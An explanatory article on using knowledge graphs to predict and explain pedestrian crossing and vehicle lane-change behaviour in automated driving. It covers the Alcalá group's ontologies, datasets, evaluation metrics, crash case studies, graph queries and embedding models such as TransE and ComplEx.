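# Knowledge graphs for explaining predictions of pedestrians and vehicles in autonomous driving

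## Predicting road users and explaining the prediction

An automated vehicle has to anticipate how other road users will move. A component called the predictor uses positions and speeds from cameras and other sensors to forecast the next few seconds, and the planning software then brakes, steers or carries on accordingly. Most recent predictors are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. They often forecast well, but a person who inspects one finds only a large set of numbers, which don't explain its forecasts. A smaller line of work, much of it from one group at the University of Alcalá in Spain, first represents the scene as a knowledge graph, a set of named facts, and derives the forecast from those facts. Researchers hope this will let engineers, crash investigators and passengers find out why the vehicle made a particular forecast.

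### The two forecasts

In the 2024 preprint *RAG-based Explainable Prediction of Road Users Behaviors for Automated Driving*, Hussien, Melo and colleagues applied the method to two tasks. The first was to predict whether a person near the road would cross within the next 30 video frames, or one second. The second was to predict whether a car on a motorway would move left, move right or stay in its lane. The group tested its lane-change predictions at one, two, three and four seconds before the car crossed the lane marking.

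The inputs also differ: posture, gaze, motion and position for a pedestrian, and sideways speed and acceleration for a car, plus its time to collision (TTC) with up to five neighbours. TTC is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed. In one recorded scene, a car was closing on a slower one while another came up fast behind it in the left lane. Six seconds before the car crossed the lane marking, the model predicted that it would keep its lane. Two seconds later, the risk from behind had dropped and the model predicted a left lane change, although the car was still driving straight.

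Other groups define pedestrian crossing prediction differently. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026), a neural network, uses about half a second of video to predict whether a person will cross one to two seconds later. Scores for "crossing prediction" in two papers can therefore come from problems of different difficulty.

Both versions concern predicting an action. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) separates this task from estimating the pedestrian's intention and assessing the encounter's risk. Someone can want to cross but stay put after seeing a car. A dataset of actions counts that person as a non-crosser.

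The running example is a pedestrian who is near the curb, walking, not looking at the car, facing left and at a middle distance from the car. (Hussien and colleagues draw a similar pedestrian closer to the car.) A careful human driver would probably slow down. Walking near the curb suggests that the pedestrian will cross, while not looking at the car could mean that they haven't noticed it or have no interest in the road. "Facing left" is also ambiguous. The direction is given as seen from the car, so the pedestrian faces the road only if they are on the right-hand pavement, and the five facts don't include which side they are on. The Alcalá predictor must estimate the probability of crossing from these five facts alone.

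### What a wrong or late forecast costs

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the vehicle's forecasts from its logs. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. Over the next four seconds the software labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her movement. It forecast that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane.

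The forecast did not put her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. At 43 mph, a car travels about 23 metres in that time but needs about 27 to stop at a constant 7 m/s², the hardest braking the system allowed. The software then delayed braking for another second, which Uber had designed it to do because the company was worried about false alarms. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but the operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

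False alarms have hurt people. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated sudden braking by Zoox's automated cars. In *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), it found that the cars contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. In one, according to Zoox's chronology, a test car in Las Vegas braked harder than necessary for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle hit it from behind.

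Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes an error in predicting the movement of cars that creep out of a driveway and then stop. Above 40 mph, the software could make "an inaccurately confident prediction" that such a car would keep coming, plan a path based on that prediction and be unable to respond in time. Zoox traced the fault after a collision in April 2025 that injured nobody.

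Facts about gaze and posture cannot help predict what a pedestrian will do while the pedestrian is out of sight. In January 2026, a nine-year-old in Santa Monica came out between two stopped vehicles into the path of a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child reported minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked to under 6 mph before impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

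The Alcalá group has tried to measure how much an early lane-change forecast helps. In *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026) simulated a car merging dangerously in front of an automated one. Without a forecast, the automated car began to brake 0.97 seconds before the collision. With one, it responded about 3.5 seconds before that moment and avoided the crash by braking or changing lane itself. These figures come from one representative run out of three for each way of driving. The comparison also somewhat overstates the benefit of prediction, because the car without a forecast ignored the merging vehicle until it had entered the lane, and most human drivers would have reacted sooner.

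### Facts, triples and ontologies

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between named things. Luettin, Monka and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Knowledge Graph-based Methods for Automated Driving*, give the usual form of a single fact, the triple: (subject, relation, object), as in (Albert Einstein, WinnerOf, Nobel Prize). With the labels of Hussien and colleagues, the standing example becomes five triples about "ped1-30", which is pedestrian 1 at video frame 30:

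- (ped1-30, LOCATION, NearFromCurb)
- (ped1-30, MOTION, Walk)
- (ped1-30, ATTENTION, NotLooking)
- (ped1-30, ORIENTATION, LeftDirection)
- (ped1-30, EGO_DISTANCE, MiddleDisToEgoVeh)

The training data also includes a sixth triple, either (ped1-30, ACTION, crossRoad) or (ped1-30, ACTION, noCrossRoad), which records whether the person then crossed the road. This triple is missing for a new pedestrian, and predicting what they will do means choosing between its two versions.

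The ontology lists the types of entity and relation that the graph may contain. In this one, ATTENTION can lead only to Looking or NotLooking. A pedestrian reading a phone and one watching a bus across the road are both classed as NotLooking, so no explanation drawn from the graph can distinguish them.

### Recordings and scores

Three of the datasets in this field, JAAD, PIE and PSI, show pedestrians filmed from a car. JAAD has 346 clips of 5 to 15 seconds, according to *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (2016), though the figure in the Alcalá papers is 348. JAAD's makers then recorded PIE in Toronto in clear weather, for estimating intentions as well as movements (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, *PIE*, 2019). PSI has 196 15-second encounters in which the car and pedestrian would have collided if neither had changed speed or direction, and Jing, Chen and colleagues (*PSI*,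 2021) added written reasons from human observers. For lane changes, the Alcalá group uses highD, which is drone footage of German motorways. nuScenes is a general driving dataset recorded from cars with cameras, radar and lidar, and researchers have since added pedestrian behaviour labels.

Four scores appear repeatedly in these studies. Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians, of whom 72 cross. A predictor labels 75 of the 100 as crossing; 63 of these do cross and 12 do not. Of the 25 it labels as not crossing, 9 cross and 16 do not.

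- Precision is the share of "cross" forecasts that were right: 63/75, or 0.84.
- Recall is the share of actual crossers that the predictor caught: 63/72, or 0.88.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.86.
- Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that were right: (63 + 16)/100, or 0.79.

With three possible manoeuvres, researchers compute F1 for each and usually report the plain average, the macro F1.

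About 72% of the pedestrians in JAAD cross, according to *Towards Explainable Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (Melo Castillo, Salinas Maldonado and Sotelo, 2025). F1 can be misleading with so many crossers. A program that always predicts "cross" would have a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.84, nearly as high as that of the predictor above. In PIE, where about 39% cross, the same program would have an F1 of 0.56.

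Published results shift in the same way. JAAD has about 2,800 pedestrians, but only 686 of them have behaviour labels, as *Pedestrian Motion State Estimation From 2D Pose* (2021) reports. Some papers test on all the pedestrians and others on only the labelled subset. *Gating Syn-to-Real Knowledge for Pedestrian Crossing Prediction in Safe Driving* (2024) gives results on both for a neural network called Pedestrian Graph+. From the full set to the subset, its accuracy falls from 0.86 to 0.70, while its F1 rises from 0.65 to 0.76 and its recall stays at 0.75. These scores imply that crossers made up roughly 18% of the cases in the full set and 63% in the subset, so an F1 score on JAAD is hard to interpret without knowing which set was used.

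### What an explanation might answer

"Why did the car predict that?" can stand for several questions, and they need different evidence. For the pedestrian at the curb they are:

- **How did the system classify the scene?** The five triples answer this. In the Tempe case the NTSB could answer it from the logs, which held each label and each forecast path with its time.
- **Which facts counted?** Perhaps closeness to the curb raised the probability of crossing a lot and the averted gaze hardly moved it.
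- **Why this outcome and not another?** This calls for a comparison. A fact that fits crossing and not crossing equally well explains neither, however prominent it is in the scene.
- **What would have changed the outcome?** One alters a fact, say from not looking to looking, and runs the predictor again.
- **What caused the behaviour?** This is a question about the street, and it has an answer even if no predictor was running.

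An answer to one question about a prediction can be useless for another. For example, closeness to the curb might carry the most weight of the five facts, but the prediction might still be "cross" without it.

Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving*, discuss a car that closes on a slower one and then moves left. A predictor may rely heavily on the short time to collision (TTC). But TTC depends on the difference in speed, so it may only pass on the effect of an earlier cause, such as slow traffic ahead. The paper presents such causal chains as part of a learned model and states that they are not definitive findings about real-world causes.

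Explaining a pedestrian's behaviour is different from explaining a model's prediction of it, as the PSI dataset shows. Jing and colleagues had 74 licensed drivers watch the videos, judge from moment to moment whether the pedestrian meant to cross in front of the car, and write down their reasons whenever that judgement changed. Between 9 and 24 people annotated each video, and they did not always agree. Their sentences explain the pedestrian's behaviour as an onlooker sees it, and the pedestrian's own reasons may have been different. A language model could learn to write such sentences very well, but they would contain no information about how a predictor had reached its forecast.

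### Inspectable models, faithful and plausible explanations

Melo Castillo and colleagues note that machine learning has no universally accepted definition of "interpretability" or "explainability" and that people often use the two terms interchangeably. It is more useful to classify explanations by where they come from. A predictor is inspectable if a person can read and check its intermediate facts and steps. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after the prediction. A familiar example is a saliency map, which marks the image regions that seem to have mattered to a neural network.

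Even the Alcalá system is only partly inspectable. It uses neural networks to detect from the video whether the pedestrian is walking, which way the body faces and where the road is. A person can check the fact "walking" against the video, but it is as hard to tell why the network produced that fact as it is with any other neural network.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what the model relied on, and plausible to the degree that it seems reasonable to a person. Suppose a crude predictor outputs "cross" for anyone near the curb and ignores everything else. We give a language model the five facts about the example pedestrian and the predictor's output, and ask for a reason. It answers that the pedestrian will cross because they are walking and have not noticed the car. Most readers would accept this explanation, but it is unfaithful because the predictor used neither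 fact. Changing the gaze to "looking" would expose the error, since the prediction would stay the same.

The written explanations in Hussien and colleagues' published system could omit facts that the forecast relied on. The system produces them by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model, here GPT-4, writes an answer from documents fetched for the question. The request to GPT-4 describes the pedestrian and already contains the outcome, but not the probabilities behind the forecast. In one JAAD clip, the system forecast a crossing and showed two supporting rules, one of which was that the pedestrian was near the road. GPT-4's explanation reads well and mentions the pedestrian's gaze, direction, fast pace and distance from the car, but not their closeness to the road. The forecast may have relied on that fact, but the paper reports no test of this, such as recomputing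 the forecast without it.

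## Describing a traffic scene as a graph of facts

The five facts about the pedestrian at the curb are derived from video. Neural networks produce estimates from the video, and the software uses cut-off values to turn these estimates into words such as NearFromCurb before writing each fact as a triple. An explanation drawn from the graph can be no better than these steps, and it normally leaves them out.

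### From video to words

Three of the five facts come from the pedestrian's pose. Melo Castillo and colleagues obtain it with PedRecNet, a network from Reutlingen University that locates a person's joints in the image and estimates the direction of the body as an angle between 0° and 360°. They sort the angles into right (the quarter-circle around 0°), left, towards the vehicle and away from it. They use the positions of the nose and eyes to judge whether the person is looking at the car. A second network classifies the person's motion from the pose. They trained it on MPOSE2021, a dataset of poses labelled with 20 general human actions, which they reduced to five classes: stand, walk, wave, run and undefined.

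The remaining two facts are distances. The YOLOPv2 network marks the drivable surface in the image, and the software compares the person's distance from that surface with a minimum that Hussien and colleagues set by experiment. They estimate the person's distance from the car by similar triangles, because people look smaller the farther away they are. The usual version of this method assumes a body height. If the software assumed 1.70 metres, it would place a 1.20-metre child who is 10 metres away at about 14 metres.

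A named range that replaces a measurement in this way is a linguistic category. The pedestrian graph uses these:

| Relation | Possible values | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| MOTION | stand, walk, wave, run, unclear | network that reads the pose |
| ORIENTATION | left, right, towards the vehicle, away from it | body angle from the pose network |
| ATTENTION | looking, not looking | nose and eye positions in the pose |
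| LOCATION | near, middle distance or far from the curb | road surface network and cut-offs |
| EGO_DISTANCE | five ranges from too near to too far | similar triangles and cut-offs |

The five facts allow 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 600 possible descriptions. Every pedestrian at every moment fits one of them, and a predictor that has only these facts must make the same prediction for any two pedestrians with the same description.

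For lane changes, Hussien and colleagues use highD's measurements, which come from drones rather than a camera on the car. They classify sideways speed and sideways acceleration as left, none or right, and the TTC with each of the five neighbouring cars as high, medium or low risk. The group derived the cut-offs for speed and acceleration from a normal distribution and took those for TTC from earlier studies. Seven features with three values each allow 2,187 descriptions. A later version of the predictor, which Manzour and colleagues used in their simulated merging tests, has 12 features. The five additions are the car's lane, its offset from the lane marking, its time headway, the lane with the largest gap ahead and the lane with the highest "attraction score".

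### How the facts link together

An ontology turns a list of facts into a graph by defining how they connect. In the Alcalá pedestrian ontology, each person appears at three levels. The top level is a generic node, Pedestrian, which stands for all pedestrians. The relation HAS_CHILD links it to a particular person, ped1, and INSTANCE_OF links ped1 to a separate node for each video frame considered, such as ped1-30, ped1-32 and ped1-34. The five facts are attached to these frame nodes, along with a record of whether the person crossed. The relations NEXT and PREVIOUS keep the frames in order.

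Facts about the generic Pedestrian node let the model score people who do not appear in the recordings used to build the graph. These people have no nodes of their own, and facts about a recorded individual such as ped1 are of no direct use in scoring them.

The lane-change ontology also has a generic node, vehicle, but it gives a car a new number in every frame, and no relation connects the numbers. In the published example, vehicle 741 is moving straight ahead with no sideways acceleration, and its recorded intention is to keep its lane. Its TTC risk is medium with the car in front, high with the car behind on the left, and low with the other three. The same car has a different number one frame earlier, so an engineer who wants to check that the risk from behind fell in the overtaking scene has to match up the frames outside the graph.

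The pedestrian graphs are fairly small. The one from JAAD has 139,624 triples and the one from PSI has 238,795. Adding if–then rules about crossing raises these to 197,381 and 302,574. Each frame node accounts for about nine triples, so the JAAD graph holds roughly 15,500 observations, an average of 26 for each of the 600 descriptions. The observations must be spread very unevenly, and some descriptions probably never occur.

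### Graphs of whole scenes

Neither Alcalá ontology contains a map of the road. In *nuScenes Knowledge Graph*, Mlodzian, Sun and colleagues converted the nuScenes driving dataset into nSKG, a graph that includes road map data. It has 56 million triples and is meant for predicting the paths of vehicles.

nSKG separates a participant, whose type and size stay the same, from a "scene participant", which is that participant at one moment. There are 23 types of participant, among them adults, children, police officers and ambulances. The map is just as detailed. Lanes break up into pieces of at most 20 metres, each with a single kind of border on either side, and relations such as switchViaSingleSolid link neighbouring pieces. The group kept links across solid lines because drivers sometimes cross them illegally. Areas where cars tend to stop have a link to the cause, for example a stop sign,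 a pedestrian crossing or oncoming traffic at a left turn. The relation isOn ties each participant to the surface under them.

The five Alcalá facts don't include which side of the road the pedestrian at the curb is on. With nSKG, a program could work this out from isOn, the pavement's position and the lane beside it. But nSKG doesn't record where people are looking, which is one of the facts the Alcalá group considers important.

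Some of nSKG's relations are based on rules of thumb. In the nuScenes map, pedestrian crossings and pavements often don't quite touch, so the group linked each crossing to the two closest pavements within 5 metres. A pavement counts as "next to" a lane if the two are within 4 metres, a threshold the group chose after plotting several cases. nSKG includes the position and type of every traffic light but not its colour, which nuScenes does not record. An explanation from this graph could therefore include the fact that a car was in a traffic light's stopping area, but not that the light was red.

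In October 2026 Nowara, Manzour and Elias (2026), in *A Semantic Knowledge Graph Construction Pipeline for Vehicle Intention Prediction in nuScenes*, took over nSKG's framework of scenes and participants and added facts that may hint at what a road user is about to do. The result is the nuScenes Intention Knowledge Graph, or NIKG. nuScenes has two labelled frames, or keyframes, per second. For each road user in each keyframe, NIKG can hold three new facts, all relative to the recording car:

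- Motion is Approaching or Receding, or Stationary if the distance changed by less than 0.5 metres since the previous keyframe.
- Position is one of eight zones around the car, such as ahead or behind on the left, out to 50 metres.
- TTC risk is High below 4 seconds, Medium from 4 to 10 seconds and Low from 10 seconds upwards. These bands come from an earlier Alcalá lane-change predictor.

The software calculates the time to collision (TTC) by dividing the current distance by the closing speed. The closing speed is the drop in distance since the last keyframe divided by the half second between keyframes.

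Nowara and colleagues ran this on the ten scenes of nuScenes mini, a small sample of the full dataset. The 404 keyframes produced 211,335 triples about 911 participants, which appear 18,538 times. To test the motion labels, they checked whether the distance kept changing in the same way over the next half-second. It did in 92.5% of 16,746 cases. The figure was 99.1% for Receding, 91.0% for Approaching and 84.7% for Stationary, which covers a narrow band that is easy to leave. This suggests the labels aren't very noisy, but it mostly reflects how seldom traffic changes its motion within half a second. The test doesn't measure how well intentions can be predicted, and the group has yet to connect NIKG to a predictor.

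### A braking car in four keyframes

Nowara and colleagues follow one car through a second and a half of a scene as it slows down ahead of the recording vehicle.

| Keyframe | Distance | Closing speed | TTC | Risk triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19.0 m | 6.4 m/s | 2.97 s | High |
| 20 | 16.9 m | 4.3 m/s | 3.88 s | High |
| 21 | 15.6 m | 2.5 m/s | 6.27 s | Medium |
| 22 | 15.6 m | 0.09 m/s | not computed | none |

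In keyframe 22 the car is still 15.6 metres away, but it no longer has a risk triple. The software writes one only when the closing speed exceeds 0.1 m/s, or 5 centimetres per keyframe, and the car had come 4.6 centimetres closer since the previous keyframe. At a closing speed just above the limit, the TTC would have been over two and a half minutes and the label would have been Low, so the missing triple here roughly means that the risk is even lower than Low.

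A missing risk triple can also mean that the software has no earlier distance to compare with. This happens when a motorcycle enters the same scene in keyframe 20, at 55.5 metres. Half a second later the motorcycle is closing at 10.2 m/s, with a TTC of 4.95 seconds and a Medium label. If it was already closing at that speed when it appeared, its TTC then was about 5.4 seconds, which is also Medium.

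Under the standard reading of OWL, the language of NIKG's ontology, a missing triple means that the answer is unknown. A program that treated a missing risk triple as "no risk" would be right about the car and wrong about the motorcycle. A careful query can distinguish the two cases, because a newly arrived road user has no motion triple either. Recording the reason with extra values such as "not closing" and "not yet measured" would be safer. Missing risk triples are common, since only 8,156 of the 18,538 observations (44%) have one.

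The cut-offs also cause problems. In keyframe 20 the car's TTC was 3.88 seconds, just inside the High band. If the measured distance had shrunk by about 7 centimetres less, the label would have been Medium. Yet a TTC of half a second would also be labelled High. TTC also assumes that nobody brakes. This driver was braking, and fairly gentle braking would have been enough to avoid a collision, but the label in a single keyframe can't show either fact. The braking is visible only in the sequence of labels High, High, Medium, none.

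Two cut-offs can conflict. In two cases in NIKG, a road user right beside the recording car is labelled both Stationary and at High risk. Each label follows correctly from its own definition. Someone 3 metres away who comes 45 centimetres closer in half a second is Stationary, because they have moved less than the 0.5 metres needed for Approaching, but is also at High risk, because the TTC is under 3 seconds.

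### What the categories leave out

Readers may also misread the graph by taking its labels in their everyday sense. In NIKG, Stationary means that the distance to the recording car has hardly changed. The label applies to a car that stays 30 metres ahead at 100 km/h, and to a pedestrian who walks across the road 8 metres in front of a stopped car. At 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian covers 70 centimetres between keyframes, but when they are straight ahead, their distance from the car changes by only about 3 centimetres. They would probably have no risk triple at that moment either. The graph still records the crossing as a change in position from front left to front to front right, but an engineer would have to know to look there.

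Straight-line distance also inflates some risks. Nowara and colleagues expected High-risk road users to be in front of the car, but 204 of the 1,892 with a position triple were beside or behind it. A car overtaking in the next lane gets closer quickly without being on a collision course. Because all three facts are relative to the recording car, NIKG cannot represent a van yielding to a cyclist or following a bus.

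The Alcalá vocabulary leaves out age and mobility aids for a different reason. *Experimental Insights Towards Explainable and Interpretable Pedestrian Crossing Prediction* (Melo, Salinas and Sotelo, 2023) reports that the group trained a detector on 1,498 images to tell children from adults and to recognise wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames. The group then dropped both features because they did little for the predictor's performance, which it attributed to there being too few such people in the datasets, JAAD and PIE. Dropping them is sensible if the aim is a good average score, but it means that a predictor working from the graph treats a child and an adult with the same five facts identically, and its explanations cannot mention age. The pedestrian graph also has no relation for zebra crossings, although the group's fuzzy-rule predictor takes them into account.

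A graph can also contain wrong facts. NIKG and nSKG use the human annotations in nuScenes, so they start from nearly perfect perception, while a car in traffic has only its own detectors. The triple (ped1-30, ATTENTION, NotLooking) looks the same whether the eye and nose positions were clear or barely visible. A graph could store a confidence value with each fact, but the Alcalá ontologies have no relation for one. They allow the value "unclear" for motion, but gaze must be recorded as either looking or not looking.

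Several facts may also be wrong at once, because motion, orientation and gaze all depend on the pose. If a parked van hides half of someone's body, all three may be wrong, but a person reading the explanation would see three separate facts that seem to support each other. Melo Castillo and colleagues selected 284 videos from JAAD and 53 from PIE for their fuzzy-rule predictor, and excluded those with poor visibility or low quality. Results on the selected videos reveal little about how often the facts are wrong at night or in heavy rain.

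In the Tempe crash, the software kept changing its label for the woman, and it treated each label as a definite fact while it lasted. The labels could be read in the logs afterwards, but that did not make them correct.

### Looking up one scene

A query is a pattern of triples with blanks in it, and the database returns everything that fits the blanks. SPARQL and Cypher are the two common query languages here. In NIKG, an engineer could use (?, ttcRisk, High) to find every high-risk road user in keyframe 20, and the braking car would be among the results. A query for every High or Medium risk in keyframe 22 would return the motorcycle but not the car. To find out why the car is missing, the engineer could look up its other triples, see that it is Stationary, and follow the links back through the earlier keyframes. A person can repeat each step and check it against the video.

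### Counting patterns across many crossings

The same kind of query can run over a whole dataset. Tan and Escandon Bailon did this for the Swedish municipality of Jönköping in *Understanding Vulnerable Road User Behavior using Spatio-Temporal Knowledge Graphs*. For four days in May 2023, sensors at two crossings near schools, one with zebra markings and one without, recorded the type, position and speed of every road user ten times a second. The researchers turned each encounter between a vehicle and a pedestrian or cyclist into its own graph, which gave 1,200 graphs for the zebra crossing and 312 for the other. The municipality's traffic engineers then listed their safety concerns at a workshop, and the researchers wrote queries to count how often each occurred.

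| Pattern | Zebra crossing (1,200) | No zebra crossing (312) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian outside the crossing area | 695 (58%) | 181 (58%) |
| Pedestrian close to a vehicle | 124 (10%) | 127 (41%) |
| Pedestrian faster than 10 km/h | 433 (36%) | 129 (41%) |
| Cyclist outside the crossing area | 68 (6%) | 3 (1%) |
| Cyclist faster than 20 km/h | 127 (11%) | 14 (4%) |

The most striking difference, in the second row, is that pedestrians and vehicles came close to each other in 41% of encounters at the unmarked crossing and 10% at the zebra crossing. This suggests that markings may keep them apart, but the evidence is weak because the crossings are on different streets with different traffic.

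The first row is more doubtful. Tan and Escandon Bailon present it as a sign of pedestrians taking shortcuts, but their published query counts any encounter in which a pedestrian is outside the crossing area in at least one frame. It would therefore include someone who walks along the pavement to the crossing and uses it properly. The query for cyclists is stricter in one way, since more than half of all the spatial relations in the encounter must be "out of area", but those relations can belong to any road user, including cars. The big gap between pedestrians and cyclists in the table may therefore come largely from the queries. Similarly, a pedestrian counts as "fast" after a single reading above 10 km/h. Many of the 433 fast pedestrians could be children running to school, and some could be sensor noise.

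Still, an outsider can find these problems in a few minutes because the definition of each pattern is short, readable text. It would be much harder to discover that a neural network had learned a poor definition of "shortcut".

The graphs could not include some of the engineers' concerns. For example, they also worried about people who look at their phones while crossing, but the sensors delete the images within 20 milliseconds to protect privacy, so the graphs contain no data about phones.

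### Finding what a planner has not practised

Queries can also show which situations are rare in a neural network's training data. In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) tried to use this as a warning signal. They converted part of the nuPlan dataset into scene graphs, one for every half-second, with 179,144 from Singapore and 72,480 from Boston. They then wrote queries for nine simple situations, such as driving on a straight road, entering a roundabout, approaching a pedestrian crossing or having a vehicle directly ahead. Several situations can apply at once, and their combination defines the type of scene.

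If c is the number of training scenes of the same type and n is the number considered sufficient, then

coverage = min(n, c) / n

competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

Complexity is the average of three scores between 0 and 1: one for the variety of things in the scene, one for the number of obstacles such as traffic cones, and one for how fast the car is going and how close other road users are. Suppose n is 2,000, a type of scene occurred 500 times in training, and its complexity is 0.4. Coverage is then 500 / 2,000 = 0.25 and competence is 0.25 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.15, which suggests the planner should not be relied on in such scenes.

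The car was approaching a pedestrian crossing in 3% of the Singapore scenes and 15% of the Boston ones. Roundabouts were very rare in both cities. The queries matched no situation in 5,457 Singapore scenes and 1,618 Boston scenes, and one of these "unknown" scenes seems to show the car in a car park. Such scenes are useful because they point to situations that nobody thought to describe.

For the main test, Braat and colleagues trained a neural planner on Singapore and ran it in Boston. If the competence score works, the planner's errors should be larger where competence is low. They were, but only slightly. The correlations between competence and four measures of error ranged from −0.087 to −0.103. The p-values, between 0.001 and 0.006, make pure chance unlikely and imply a sample of about a thousand scenes. But a correlation of −0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in the errors.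 In the lower half of the competence range the miss rate actually rose with competence. (A miss is a scene where even the planner's best path ended more than 2 metres from the true endpoint.)

Braat and colleagues offer two reasons. A planner can get an unfamiliar scene right, as when it predicted that the car would stay put behind a stationary vehicle, and the graph may lack the features that make a scene hard. The second reason looks important. The nine queries include one for a pedestrian crossing but none for pedestrians, so an empty crossing and one with a child stepping onto it count as the same type of scene and have the same coverage. As it stands, the method describes a dataset well but is a poor way to decide when a vehicle should stop relying on its planner.

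### Answering questions by symbolic operations

Someone investigating a forecast may prefer to ask questions in plain English. A language model can answer them from a scene graph, but it can miscount or confuse left and right. A program that operates directly on the graph avoids these mistakes. To answer "How many moving cars are in front of me?", it selects the cars, keeps those that are moving and in front, and counts them.

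In *From Scene Graphs to Answers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined graph operations with a language model. Their program first tries to answer a question using graph operations alone. If it can't parse the question, or if more than one answer remains possible, it passes the question and relevant facts from the graph to the language model, a form of RAG. They tested the program on 5,916 questions about the same 404 keyframes that NIKG covers.

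With GPT-5.4-mini as the language model, the combined system answered 80.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 75.2% for the language model working from retrieved facts alone. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 77.9% and 71.3%. Counting improved most, by 10 and 13 percentage points. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because scores on questions that compare two objects differed by about 2 points even though the language model answered them in both set-ups. The overall gains of 5.5 and 6.6 points are well above that.

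Wang and colleagues also tested a purely symbolic program that had a wider set of rules and had to attempt every question. It scored 61.4% overall and only 51.4% on counting, well below either language model. Counting the objects is trivial once the program has the right set, but working out which objects the question refers to is difficult. Much of the combined system's benefit therefore comes from abstaining on the right questions. The combined system was also about 30% faster than GPT-5.4-mini alone, but it still took 15 seconds per question, which is acceptable for investigators but too slow for a moving car.

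All these scores come from graphs built on human annotations, and they would presumably be lower with a car's own detectors. Even the annotations have gaps. Where nuScenes has no information about an object's motion, Wang and colleagues' software fills in a default, "stopped" for vehicles and "standing" for pedestrians, which is the opposite of the approach in NIKG. The program can then give a definite answer about a vehicle whose motion nobody recorded, and the graph they describe doesn't mark which facts are defaults.

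## Turning the graph into vectors

A query can only return triples that are already in the graph, and the graph has no triple for whether the pedestrian at the curb will cross. An embedding model can still score a missing triple like this one. The model gives every entity and relation a vector, which is a list of numbers, and computes a triple's score from its three vectors. Training adjusts the vectors until the triples in the graph score higher than made-up ones, in the hope that true triples outside the graph will score well too.

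### Scoring two triples by hand

The Alcalá lane-change predictor uses a model called TransE, which treats a relation as a step from one entity to another. If h, r and t are the vectors of the subject, relation and object, then

score = −‖h + r − t‖

This score is minus the distance between the end of the step and the object, so the best possible score is 0. Suppose ped1-30 is at (1, 2) and MOTION is the step (2, −1). The step ends at (3, 1). If Walk is at (3.3, 1.4), it is 0.5 away, and the true triple (ped1-30, MOTION, Walk) scores −0.5. If Stand is at (0, 5), it is 5 away, and the false triple (ped1-30, MOTION, Stand) scores −5.

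The pedestrian predictor uses ComplEx, whose coordinates are complex numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. The score is the real part of a three-way product, added up over the coordinates:

score = Re(h₁r₁t̄₁ + h₂r₂t̄₂ + …)

The bar reverses the sign of the imaginary part. Let ped1-30 be (1 + i, 2), MOTION (i, 1) and Walk (−1 + i, 1). The first coordinates give (1 + i) × i × (−1 − i) = 2 and the second give 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, so the true triple scores 4. If Stand is (1 − i, 0.5), the two products are −2 and 1, so the false triple scores −1. The bar also makes the score depend on the order of the two entities. The nonsensical triple (Walk, MOTION, ped1-30) scores 0, but with real numbers it would score the same as the true one.

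### Learning from corrupted triples

A graph contains only facts that somebody recorded as true, so the training software has to invent false ones. Tabacof and Costabello (2019), in *Probability Calibration for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models*, describe the usual procedure, which replaces either the subject or the object of a true triple with another entity from the graph. A loss function then measures how badly the model separates the true triple from its corrupted versions. The Alcalá predictors use the self-adversarial loss:

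loss = −log σ(γ + s) − Σ wᵢ log σ(−γ − sᵢ)

Here s is the score of the true triple, sᵢ are the scores of the corrupted ones, γ is a fixed margin, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for corrupted triples with higher scores, which are the more plausible ones.

With γ = 3 and Stand as the only corruption, the two TransE scores above give a loss of 0.08 + 0.13 = 0.21. If Stand were only 1 away from the end of the step, the second term would be 2.13, and training would push Stand and that point apart. Training makes a very large number of these small adjustments.

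Random corruption does not suit the pedestrian graph well. The JAAD graph has roughly 15,500 nodes for pedestrians at particular moments and only five for kinds of motion. A random replacement for Walk is therefore nearly always a pedestrian, which produces an absurd triple such as (ped1-30, MOTION, ped88-12), and is one of the other four motions only about once in 3,900 draws. Replacing the subject can produce a true triple instead of a false one, because the other pedestrian may also be walking. The weights in the loss reduce the problem of absurd triples but worsen that of accidentally true ones, which tend to score high.

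### When to stop, and with what settings

Too much training can fit the vectors to quirks of the training triples, so the software checks progress on held-back triples. It ranks each one by score against its corrupted versions, usually after leaving out any corruption that is true. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank. If three held-back triples rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. Hits@K is the share of held-back triples that rank in the top K, so here Hits@1 is 0.33 and Hits@3 is 0.67. With early stopping, training ends once the MRR stops improving.

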